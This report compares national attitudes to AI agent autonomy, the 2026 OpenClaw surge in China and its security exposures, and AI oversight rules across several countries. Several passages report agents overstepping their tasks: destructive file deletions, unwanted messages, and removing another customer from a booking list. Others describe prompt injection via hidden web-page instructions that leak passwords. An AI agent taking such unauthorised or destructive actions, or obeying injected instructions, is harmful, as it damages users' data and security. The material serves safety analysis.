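The choice of firms also affects a survey's results. All of Blackbox's respondents in Singapore were directly responsible for AI, and a company without any AI is unlikely to employ such a person. IMDA's figures for 2024 imply that if 95 of every 100 firms were small, 17 percent of all firms would have adopted AI. A survey that sampled equal numbers of small and larger firms without reweighting them would report 39 percent.

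People at different levels of the same company may also disagree. Three-quarters of Blackbox's respondents in Singapore were owners, top executives or senior managers. FutureCIO contrasts their answers with a Salesforce survey of office workers, in which only 6 percent in Singapore called AI a core part of their daily work, compared with 11 percent globally. Executives may know about pilots that most employees never see, but they may also assume that if the company paid for a tool, staff use it.

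### Japan and India

Surveys of individuals put India far ahead of Japan. EY, for example, classed India as a "Pioneer" market and Japan as "Lagging". Business surveys also put India ahead. OutSystems found that Indian firms were among the most likely to describe their agent capability as "advanced" or "expert", while more Japanese firms were at an intermediate stage. In KPMG's survey, 79 percent of Indian companies reported meaningful value from AI, the highest share in Asia-Pacific, where the average was 69 percent.

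These results are about capability and benefits. A beginner that connected a simple agent to its bank account with no limit would be granting more autonomy than an "expert" company whose sophisticated agents stop at every payment. India also had the highest autonomy score in Blackbox's survey, at 71.8, but this was only two points above the regional average, and the survey had no Japanese sample for comparison.

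Indian executives may also rate their companies more generously. In KPMG's survey, four in five said they were making strong progress towards a fully integrated workforce of people and AI, compared with 60 percent globally. Asking an Indian and a Japanese bank the same narrow questions would be more informative. Examples include the largest payment an agent can make alone and how often staff stopped an agent's payment last month. Both banks could answer from their records, without judging how advanced they were.

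### Custom, staff, software and government

An obvious cultural explanation for Japan's caution is *ringi*, the process by which many Japanese companies circulate a proposal among managers for approval. An agent that acts alone doesn't fit easily into this process, but AI can also support it. The white paper describes a tool from Itochu Techno-Solutions that drafts the requirements for new software and estimates its benefits. The company says the tool helps projects get through *ringi*.

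Centralised decision-making doesn't predict the national pattern either. The earlier study of manufacturing firms found that plant managers had little freedom in China, India and Japan, yet Chinese and Indian companies now report more advanced use of AI than Japanese ones. Custom might still affect which approval steps a company keeps, but none of these surveys measured both custom and approval steps.

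**Labour shortages.** A company that can't hire enough people has a reason to let agents do more. Science Japan reports that smaller Japanese firms surveyed by the research company Teikoku Databank saw greater benefits from generative AI, probably because they were short of staff. However, small firms in the white paper were less likely than large ones to have a policy of using it, possibly because they had nobody to set it up.

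Japanese managers were also about as likely as American and German managers to expect AI to relieve staff shortages. In the white paper, 27 percent of Japanese managers named this as a likely effect, compared with 25 percent in the United States, 29 percent in Germany and 39 percent in China. The Chinese figure may be high partly because Chinese managers selected eight of the ten listed effects, good and bad, more often than Japanese managers did.

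**Old software and scattered data.** An agent can't issue a refund if it has no access to the order system. Only a quarter of Japanese firms with an organised AI effort had connected generative AI to company data, compared with more than half in each of the other countries. In Dynatrace's survey, 60 percent of respondents in Asia-Pacific called technical challenges the main obstacle to advancing agents, the highest share of any region. The lack of data connections in Japan would hold back even an enthusiastic company, though executives may prefer to blame technology rather than their own reluctance.

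How much firms check AI may also depend on how they use it. Japanese firms were less likely than firms in the other countries to review AI products before launch or evaluate them afterwards. The ministry thinks this is because those other firms more often put generative AI into products for customers, and so have more reason to check it. Within Japan, large and small firms were about equally likely to carry out regular evaluations (30 percent and 28 percent).

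Strict rules don't necessarily lead firms to grant agents less autonomy. Financial companies in Blackbox's survey scored 73.1 on autonomy, almost the same as IT companies (73.7), and had the highest scores for responsibility and traceability. Rules that require good records may make managers more willing to let agents act, but banks also have more money to spend on agents and auditors.

Customers can have a similar effect. In the Philippines, 73 percent of respondents said their organisations audited how they governed AI. According to Blackbox, speakers at the launch event attributed many of these audits to outsourcing contracts, because foreign clients wanted proof of controls before signing. Readers of a survey could easily mistake audits required by foreign clients for evidence of national caution.

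**Government targets.** In May 2026, China set a goal of 70 percent adoption of AI agents across its major industries by 2027, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The government also approved 19 specific uses, including smart manufacturing and financial risk control, and encouraged state bodies to buy agents for them. These measures could speed up adoption, but they also give managers a reason to call existing software an agent. They can't explain why Chinese firms led the Japanese white paper's comparison, because that survey ended in February, before these measures were announced.

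Whether China meets its 70 percent target will depend heavily on what it counts as using agents. If Chinese industry resembled OutSystems' worldwide sample, in which 96 percent of organisations used agents in some capacity, it would already have passed the target. If it resembled Blackbox's regional sample and only multi-step work with limited human input counted, it would be less than halfway there. The same policy requires users to keep the final decision, so companies could reach full adoption without letting agents do anything important on their own.

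## The spread of OpenClaw in 2026 and whether delegation habits affect safety

If people in one country give AI agents more autonomy than people in another, they may also have more accidents. A cultural explanation of those accidents needs each of these steps to hold:

1. Culture makes people willing to give agents broader permissions, such as access to every file on a computer instead of one folder.
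2. The same people keep fewer approval steps.
3. With fewer approval steps, they check less of what the agent does.
4. Less checking leads to more accidents, or worse ones.

The surveys and experiments give some support to step 1, although they can't separate culture from income and experience. None of them compares the approval settings of people in different countries who use the same agent, so step 2 is untested. Steps 3 and 4 have better evidence, mostly from programmers. In March 2026, OpenClaw spread through China so quickly that many commentators took it as a sign that Chinese people readily delegate to AI.

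### Approvals, checking and accidents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or flaws with no known victims. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40 percent involved permanent loss.

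In 80 of the 290 reports (28 percent), one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". That share doesn't show how much the setting raises the risk, because nobody knows how common it is in sessions that go well. If programmers use it in 10 percent of sessions, reported trouble is about 3.4 times as frequent with it as without it, but if they use it in 28 percent, the setting makes no difference.

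Approval steps also fail. In 31 reports, the user saw a request that didn't show what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking setup script, which can contain any instructions. In 185 reports, they listed only mistakes by the model or weaknesses in the software around it as causes, not user review.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports on participants who could write standing rules about when an agent had to ask them for approval. Their agents carried out 148 actions that overstepped the task, and the participants had approved 133 of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

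Fewer approval steps don't always mean less supervision, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to replace one kind of checking with another, which weakens step 3.

A small extension of the earlier cost model shows how much national differences in approval could matter. As before, $e$ is the agent's error rate, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $c$ the share of mistakes that checking catches. If people keep an approval step for a share $a$ of tasks, the expected loss per task is

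$$eL(1 - ac)$$

We can set $a$ to the share of people in Blackbox's consumer survey who wanted to approve an agent's actions first, which was 73 percent in mainland China and 78 percent in Hong Kong. If people catch 80 percent of mistakes, losses per task are 11 percent higher in mainland China than in Hong Kong. If they are tired and catch only 20 percent, the gap shrinks to 1 percent, but losses more than double in both places. Under these assumptions, how well people check affects losses far more than the difference between the two populations does.

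### What OpenClaw could do

OpenClaw users pick a model from an AI company, and the software supplies instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software and a memory of earlier work (Gordon 2026, *'Raise a lobster'*). OpenClaw can regularly check a user's email and answer some of it, or make reservations. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*, users often give it wide access to their files and command line, sometimes with root privileges, which allow it to change almost anything on the machine.

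Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, shows that the number of visible installations grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January 2026.

The craze in China came a few weeks later. On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. People called using it "raising a lobster", after the software's logo. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes a retired electronics worker who hoped OpenClaw would organise what he knew about his industry, and a primary school parents' group chat that had filled up with talk of lobsters. Others used the software to pick stocks or buy lottery tickets.

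Many installations had a control panel that anyone on the internet could reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' computer security, counted 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses in February. An attacker could have run commands on 12,812 of them and taken over the machine.

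Infosecurity Magazine puts the share of vulnerable installations at 63 percent, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts it at 35.4 percent. The two figures probably measure different things. If 12,812 installations were 35.4 percent of the total, the total was about 36,200, which would have been the scan's count at some point before it reached 40,214. The lower figure would then be the share that an attacker could take over, and the higher one would include other known weaknesses.

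It isn't clear how many owners chose to expose their agents. Censys writes that OpenClaw accepts connections only from the user's own machine by default. But SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026), summarising SecurityScorecard's research, says that the default setting accepts connections from the whole internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, attributes the exposure to configuration mistakes, cloud hosting and, in some cases, the user's own choice. A retiree who had paid someone to install the software might not have known that the panel was public.

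SecurityScorecard argues that the immediate danger of OpenClaw is "not autonomy, but access". An attacker who takes over the machine can run commands directly, bypassing any approvals the owner requires. Delegation still affects how bad the damage is, since the attacker inherits every account and file the agent could reach.

Attackers can also trick an agent without taking over the machine. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) summarises an advisory from China's computer emergency team about instructions hidden in web pages. An agent summarising such a page may write a link containing the user's passwords or keys. If the chat app previews links automatically, the secret reaches the attacker before anyone clicks. An approval step for sending messages would help only if the user noticed something odd about the link.

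### Warnings and bans

Chinese officials began warning about OpenClaw before the queues formed. On 5 February, CGTN reports, the industry ministry told users through its vulnerability database to close unnecessary public access and review the agent's permissions. By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning against installing it on office devices.

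ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a copy of Bloomberg's report, says that some employees could not install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices required only prior approval. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions a separate warning from the central bank. Reuters found that some brokerages and universities had also banned it.

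A centre under the Ministry of Public Security followed on 13 March with advice to keep OpenClaw installations off the public internet and let agents run only commands on an approved list (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*).

Local governments were promoting the software at the same time. Shenzhen Government Online describes plans for "Lobster service zones" offering free deployment in Longgang district, and a "Government Lobster" that helps officials in Futian district with routine work. A data security worker told Reuters that the contrast with the central government's warnings felt "contradictory". A bank clerk in Shenzhen could have been banned from using the software at work but offered free installation elsewhere in the city, so it makes little sense to speak of one Chinese attitude to OpenClaw.

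### Counting the lobsters

The figures that made China look exceptional come from SecurityScorecard, as cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. In mid-March, at the height of the Chinese craze for OpenClaw, SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active instances in China and 48,900 in the United States. China has about 1.41 billion people and the United States about 340 million, so China had 60 instances per million people and the United States had 144, or 2.4 times as many.

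Even 85,000 instances is only one for every 16,600 people in China. City News Service quotes an executive who said that 99 percent of the public didn't have OpenClaw, and on this count the share without it would be well above 99 percent. The people who queued in Shenzhen were a tiny, self-selected group, whichever country was ahead in adoption.

Other counts differ widely. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), a security blog post, used Censys data from the end of March, while *ASTELD* cites much higher figures from about the same time.

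| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Worldwide | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | United States first, then China and Singapore |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | China first, then the United States and Singapore |
| 13 March | Ministry of Public Security centre, in Zhao | Over 200,000 | About 23,000 in China |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard, in Council on Foreign Relations | Not given | 85,000 in China, 48,900 in the United States |
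| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | 63,070 | About half on Chinese companies' clouds |
| Late March | Checks cited in *ASTELD* | Over 500,000 | Not given |

SecurityScorecard's figure for China is almost four times the ministry centre's, although the two date from about the same week. On the centre's figure, China would have had 16 instances per million people and about a ninth of the world total. The scanners used different methods, and the ranking of countries depends on which scanner is used, so it is poor evidence about culture.

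A scan also shows where a server is, which may not be where its user lives. Singapore, with a population of about six million, came third in both early rankings. Its residents may be very keen on agents, but people from other countries also rent servers there. At least 30 percent of the installations Censys found in January were on Alibaba's cloud, though Censys warns that its methods may exaggerate this share.

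Scans miss most agents that run on a laptop at home or behind a secure connection. China Innovation Watch reports that Tencent's cloud alone had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users, more than SecurityScorecard found in all of China. Suppose 100,000 people use OpenClaw in each of two countries, but 60 percent run it on visible rented servers in the first country and only 20 percent do in the second. A scan would find 60,000 users in the first and 20,000 in the second, making OpenClaw look three times as popular in the first.

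Instance counts also don't measure the number of users, because a programmer may run several agents and a family may share one. SecurityScorecard's February scan found 1.4 installations per internet address.

Ollama lets people run language models on their own machines but doesn't act on their behalf as OpenClaw does. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) finds that China accounted for 29 percent of exposed Ollama servers and the United States for 22 percent, after weighting each address by the number of days it was visible. Because China also leads in exposed software that involves much less delegation, part of its lead in OpenClaw probably comes from how people there host software.

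None of these scans recorded approval settings. An exposed agent might have asked its owner before sending each email, while one the scans missed might have deleted the whole inbox unsupervised.

### Why the surge happened in China

Chinese companies removed most of the work of setting up OpenClaw. Its early versions required users to type commands and obtain access keys for a model, which is hard for non-programmers. Tencent's engineers set it up for people in person, and several companies offered "one-click" versions. Installers charged 100 to 500 yuan for help at home. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Beijing programmer whose installation business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks.

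The cloud companies had a commercial reason to offer free installation. Users still had to pay for servers, bandwidth and calls to AI models, according to China Innovation Watch. An agent that works all day uses far more paid computing than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com were competing for the same customers. Tencent could also connect its agents to WeChat, where people already chat and pay.

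Local governments also offered funding. Gordon reports that in Longgang, a founder who was a company's sole shareholder could apply for up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses of OpenClaw in robotics and industry. These grants gave applicants a reason to install the agent regardless of what they thought of it.

American users had less help. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic began charging Claude Code subscribers extra to use OpenClaw, and that Instagram and WhatsApp had no one-click connections. Employers may have differed too. Steinberger said that some American companies might fire people for using OpenClaw, while in many Chinese ones "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". This is his impression, and a Chinese employee who installed the agent to keep her job would be obeying her boss rather than showing that she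 trusted the software.

Another explanation is cultural. Jan Wuppermann, an executive at the technology company NTT Data, told Gordon that young people in China belong to a "high-tech adoption culture" and often reason, "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." That could explain why so many people tried OpenClaw. It is a weaker explanation of delegation, because people who try a tool just because it's available may give it access only to an empty folder. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) attributes much of the hype to fear of missing out, which is also different from trust.

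The timing favours the practical explanations. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the United States had more instances than China, even without adjusting for population. A Chinese technology outlet blamed the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Interest had also collapsed worldwide. According to Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), weekly downloads through one main channel peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March, then fell back to their pre-craze level.

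Deep national values change too slowly to explain why OpenClaw rose in March and fell by September, but promotions and later bills could. Culture may still have made the promotions more effective. Researchers could test this by comparing Chinese cities that offered free installation and grants with similar cities that didn't. If OpenClaw spread nearly as fast in the cities without these offers, Wuppermann's explanation would be much more plausible. Installations surged in Beijing, Shanghai and provinces with large technology industries, according to the security centre's data. This suggests that access to engineers and companies mattered, but those places differ from the rest of China in many other ways.

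### Looking for accident rates

OpenClaw caused accidents. Chinese "lobster victims" complained of agents that deleted documents or disobeyed orders, and some installers began selling services to remove the software and recover lost files. Elsewhere, one user said the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after gaining access to iMessage. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list.

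The incident records don't show whether such accidents were more frequent in China. In the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* describes more than 1,800 exposed installations that leaked keys, passwords and other data, and *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities* covers data loss and password theft. Neither entry breaks down the incidents by country, and Zhong and colleagues don't break down their 290 reports that way either.

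*How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet*, by DataDome, which sells protection against bots, gives the regions of installations that attackers had taken over. DataDome found the highest concentration in South and Southeast Asia, large clusters in the United States and Europe, and only small pockets in East Asia. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if China's enthusiasm for OpenClaw had made users there less safe.

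But DataDome could see only the hijacked agents that visited its customers' websites, which mainly belonged to travel and retail companies. Attackers routed some of the traffic through other people's connections, and the apparent locations were often inconsistent. DataDome also doesn't say how many installations each region had, so its map can't show where owners were most likely to lose control of an agent.

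News reports have the same problem. If newspapers in country L reported 200 accidents from a million agent tasks, and those in country M reported 100 from 200,000 tasks, L would have twice as many reported accidents, but M's rate would be two and a half times as high. Even these rates would be misleading if L's newspapers were more likely to report OpenClaw accidents than M's. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about OpenClaw, notes that such posts may overrepresent experiences worth writing about, and that its data don't show whether several posts came from the same user.

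There is reasonable evidence that delegation habits affect safety among programmers, but none from comparisons between countries. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful actions per thousand tasks in each country, for the same version of an agent doing similar work. Companies that host agents could calculate this from their logs, along with how often users had turned approvals off.

### Should approval settings depend on the country?

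A developer might still want to adapt an agent to each market. An approval step protects only people who leave it on, and people turn it off when they get too many requests. Zhong and colleagues describe a programmer who disabled deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. If people in one country are especially impatient with interruptions, a version that asks for approval less often might keep more of them from switching to YOLO mode.

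Sensible settings also depend on local conditions. A limit of 50 euros on unapproved purchases would be trivial for some users and a large part of a week's income for others. Refund rights differ too. An agent inside an app that holds a person's messages and money can do more harm than one confined to a calendar. Wording also needs local testing, because bilinguals in the overreliance experiments treated the same degree of confidence differently in Japanese and English.

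These are good reasons to adapt agents to prices, laws, apps and languages, and a developer can act on them without assuming that Koreans defer to machines or that Germans like rules.

Defaults based on national attitudes would achieve very little, because people differ much more within countries than between them. The variances from the 35-country survey, 0.541 between countries and about 3.02 between people in the same country, allow a rough estimate. Suppose each person's ideal approval setting varied in the same proportions. Compared with a single worldwide default, the best possible default for each country would reduce the typical mismatch between setting and person by

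$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{3.02}{3.02 + 0.541}} \approx 8\%$$

The other 92 percent would remain. The estimate relies on questions about AI doctors and teachers, so the figure for approval settings could be quite different, but national differences would have to be several times larger for country defaults to remove more than half. Asking each user a question or two about payments and emails could do better, and participants in the Stanford forum preferred being asked over having an agent guess from their location. An agent that took its settings from the local network might also start paying without permission when its owner arrived in another country.

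Developers could instead use the same minimum safeguards everywhere and let people decide whether to add more. The same minimum makes sense across cultures because the consequences that justify it don't depend on culture. For example, a deleted photograph with no backup is lost wherever its owner lives. For OpenClaw, the minimum could include a control panel that can't be reached from the internet, a password, and access only to the folders and accounts a task needs. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

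User choice alone isn't enough to prevent overreach. In the study of user-written rules, participants blocked less overreach with their own rules than people did with a standard design that kept a human in the loop. Users who tell an agent to ask first can still approve nearly everything. This is an argument for making some safeguards hard to remove, even for people who want to give agents more autonomy.

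A strict minimum can be narrow if the software makes mistakes reversible, which would limit the extra requests and fatigue it causes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and asks before the agent reads sensitive files. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Such a system can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so actions like these are the ones that warrant a user's attention.

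Software can also respond to how a person behaves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring for low-quality approvals and adding friction to keep reviewers engaged. An agent could slow down for someone who had approved 30 requests in a minute and interrupt less when a user examined changes carefully. That would address poor checking directly, without using nationality to estimate who checks poorly.

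Nobody can force minimum safety settings on every copy of OpenClaw, because it is open source and anyone can edit it. But most of the people in the queue at Tencent were not going to edit it and would keep whatever settings the engineer chose. The cloud companies, which installed the agent for thousands of customers at a time, could have set it up with a closed panel and an approval step for irreversible actions.

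## The rules governments have written for AI agents, and whether they follow public attitudes

A government could require every company that installs AI agents to include an approval step for payments, whatever its customers preferred. If governments wrote stricter rules where the public was more cautious, the law would be another way for national attitudes to affect how much agents do alone.

Rules on human oversight can require an agent to wait for a person's approval before it acts, or require only that someone be able to stop or overrule it. For example, an approval rule would hold a payment until an accountant agreed to it, while an intervention rule would let the agent send the payment without waiting for her.

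### The European Union, Japan and South Korea

The EU's AI Act is the oldest of these laws. It was proposed in 2021 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), before ChatGPT existed, and entered into force in August 2024. It has no category for agents, and its strictness depends mainly on a system's purpose. The purposes it lists as high-risk include hiring, marking exams and judging creditworthiness.

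Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

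The measures must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Other articles require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 is almost entirely about people's ability to intervene. It requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must then confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

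Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The amendments to the EU AI Act did not change the content of the oversight duties, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also describes the amendments as mainly a change of deadlines in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. But they also added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

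Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law sets up a government headquarters for AI policy and tells companies to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines. It also doesn't require a person, rather than an AI, to make any particular decision.

Japan's communications and economy ministries first published the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024. The guidelines recommend that companies consider bringing in human judgment at suitable points, so that AI doesn't decide alone. They are voluntary, and each company decides which points are suitable.

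South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it singles out certain uses, termed "high-impact", including medical devices, nuclear power, hiring and loan screening. Companies that supply AI for these uses must have a plan for managing risks, be able to explain the system's results and arrange for people to supervise it.

Korean penalties are much milder than European ones. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), several hundred times less than the EU's 15 million euros. A company that failed to supervise its AI would normally be ordered to fix the problem first, and would risk a fine only if it ignored the order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As of December 2026, companies were unlikely to be fined under either the European or the Korean duty of human oversight.

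### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that companies limit in advance what an agent can access, make named people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train its users.

Unlike Article 14, the framework recommends that companies define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, as well as allowing people to intervene. Its examples include high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also warns that people who receive too many requests may approve them without thinking, and recommends that companies check whether their human oversight works.

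Singapore has some of the most specific advice on approval, but compliance is voluntary. Companies are still legally responsible for what their agents do.

### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central bodies issued guidelines on agents, titled *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives a complete English translation. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls China's approach "top-down", because it starts from 19 priority uses, and contrasts it with Singapore's "bottom-up" framework.

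The sixth of the guidelines' 38 points concerns who decides. It divides decisions into three classes:

1. Decisions reserved for the user.
2. Decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises it.
3. Decisions that the agent may make on its own.

The guidelines call for clear boundaries between these classes and clear permissions for each, but they don't assign any decisions to a class. Later standards, or the companies themselves, would have to specify whether an agent may delete a file or pay a bill on its own.

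The guidelines also leave unclear what counts as authorisation. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes a Nubia phone with a built-in agent. When the user says, "Home at 6 pm, book me a car," the agent works out the destination, opens a taxi service and chooses the car and route. The guidelines could be read as accepting the spoken request as authorisation for the whole trip or, more strictly, as requiring the agent to show the fare and wait for approval.

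For decisions in the third class, users have the right to know what the agent does on its own and the final say over it. The agent must also stay within what the user has authorised. These rules are closer to intervention than approval, since an agent that had to ask first would not be deciding on its own.

The right to know could mean a message before the agent acts or a log that the user can read afterward. The timing affects how useful the final say is. A user who learns that an agent has drafted a letter can still change it, but if the agent has already sent money to a fraudster, the final say comes too late unless the bank can recall the payment.

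Point 11 makes the rules stricter for "sensitive sectors and key industries". In these areas, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator decide which uses of agents to permit. They can require companies to register an agent with them, have it tested and recall it if it proves unsafe. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules.

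The guidelines don't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects finance, healthcare, transport, energy, government services, courts and public security to face the heavier duties. This is a reasonable guess, and the guidelines separately support compulsory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. But a company can't tell from point 11 alone whether its agent needs testing.

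### Are the Chinese guidelines binding?

The official documents don't support some accounts that describe these guidelines as binding law. For example, Nair (2026) claims in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* that they became binding on 15 July 2026, together with a set of rules on humanlike AI.

The guidelines contain no start date and no penalties. Their last section tells government departments to coordinate, work out supporting policies and monitor progress. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) describes the guidelines as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's earlier "AI Plus" initiative. The government's English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls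 them "implementation guidelines".

The July date applies to the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which cover AI that imitates human personality and conversation. Digital Policy Alert lists a consultation on these measures, their adoption on 10 April and their entry into force on 15 July. Its tracker entry for the agent guidelines, *China*, lists them as adopted on 8 May and gives no later date. The names also fit this difference, since Chinese ministries usually call binding rules "measures" or "provisions" and policy documents "opinions".

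Experts on Chinese policy read the guidelines the same way. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions". In *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Chinese coverage, the lawyer Wang Xinrui describes a supporting document for the AI Plus policy, aimed at public bodies, state-owned companies and large platforms, and expects legislation to follow. The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in China*, also lists the AI Plus policy itself under guidance and strategy.

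A policy document can still change what Chinese companies do. A state-owned company would be unwise to ignore instructions from three central bodies, and parts of the guidelines have begun to turn into firmer rules. On 4 November, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Douyin and other organisations issued a voluntary pact on agents to carry out the guidelines' section on self-regulation, according to the business magazine Caijing.

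Two days later, the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. Phones need a licence to connect to Chinese networks, so the ministry can enforce its conditions. National Business Daily reports that these devices must pass tests of how well the agent works with them, an assessment of fraud risk and a check of their anti-fraud features. The agents should also carry a unique identity code.

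The makers of other apps also gain some control. Shanghai Securities News reports that they must sign a statement saying whether an agent may operate their app, and that agents may not access apps without permission. A bank could therefore block a phone's agent from its payment app even if the phone's owner wanted to allow it. The ministry had already licensed the Nubia phone in August and four more in September, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

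Courts also shape the rules. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which providers of generative AI software are liable only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous the система is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users. Companies that sell highly autonomous agents therefore have a financial reason to add safeguards, including approval steps, even without a rule about which decisions need them.

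### The United States

The United States has no federal law on human oversight of AI agents. Nair cites a Congressional Research Service report, updated on 6 July 2026, that found no known government guidance specifically on agentic AI. Nair made a mistake about China, so this claim may also be wrong, but it is consistent with the lack of any general federal AI law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology began developing standards for agents in early 2026, but its standards are usually voluntary.

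Older American law does deal with software that acts alone. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a valid contract even if nobody knew about it or reviewed it. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but the principle is nearly the opposite of a rule requiring human approval.

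Some states also regulate automated decisions about people. California, for example, has rules on automated decisions in hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. Whether these rules apply depends on what kind of decision a system makes, much as it does in the EU and South Korea.

### Paying a supplier's invoice

Suppose a furniture maker receives an invoice for 4,000 euros from a timber supplier. Its AI agent matches the invoice to an order and sends the money. This is how the same payment looks under each set of AI rules:

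| Place | Must a person approve the payment? | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No | No, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use |
| Japan | No, though the guidelines recommend considering human judgment | No |
| South Korea | No, because this is not a high-impact use | No |
| Singapore | Recommended, because payments are hard to reverse | Recommended |
| China | Depends on how the company classifies the payment | Yes under the guidelines, which are not binding |
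| United States | No federal rule on agents | No federal rule on agents |

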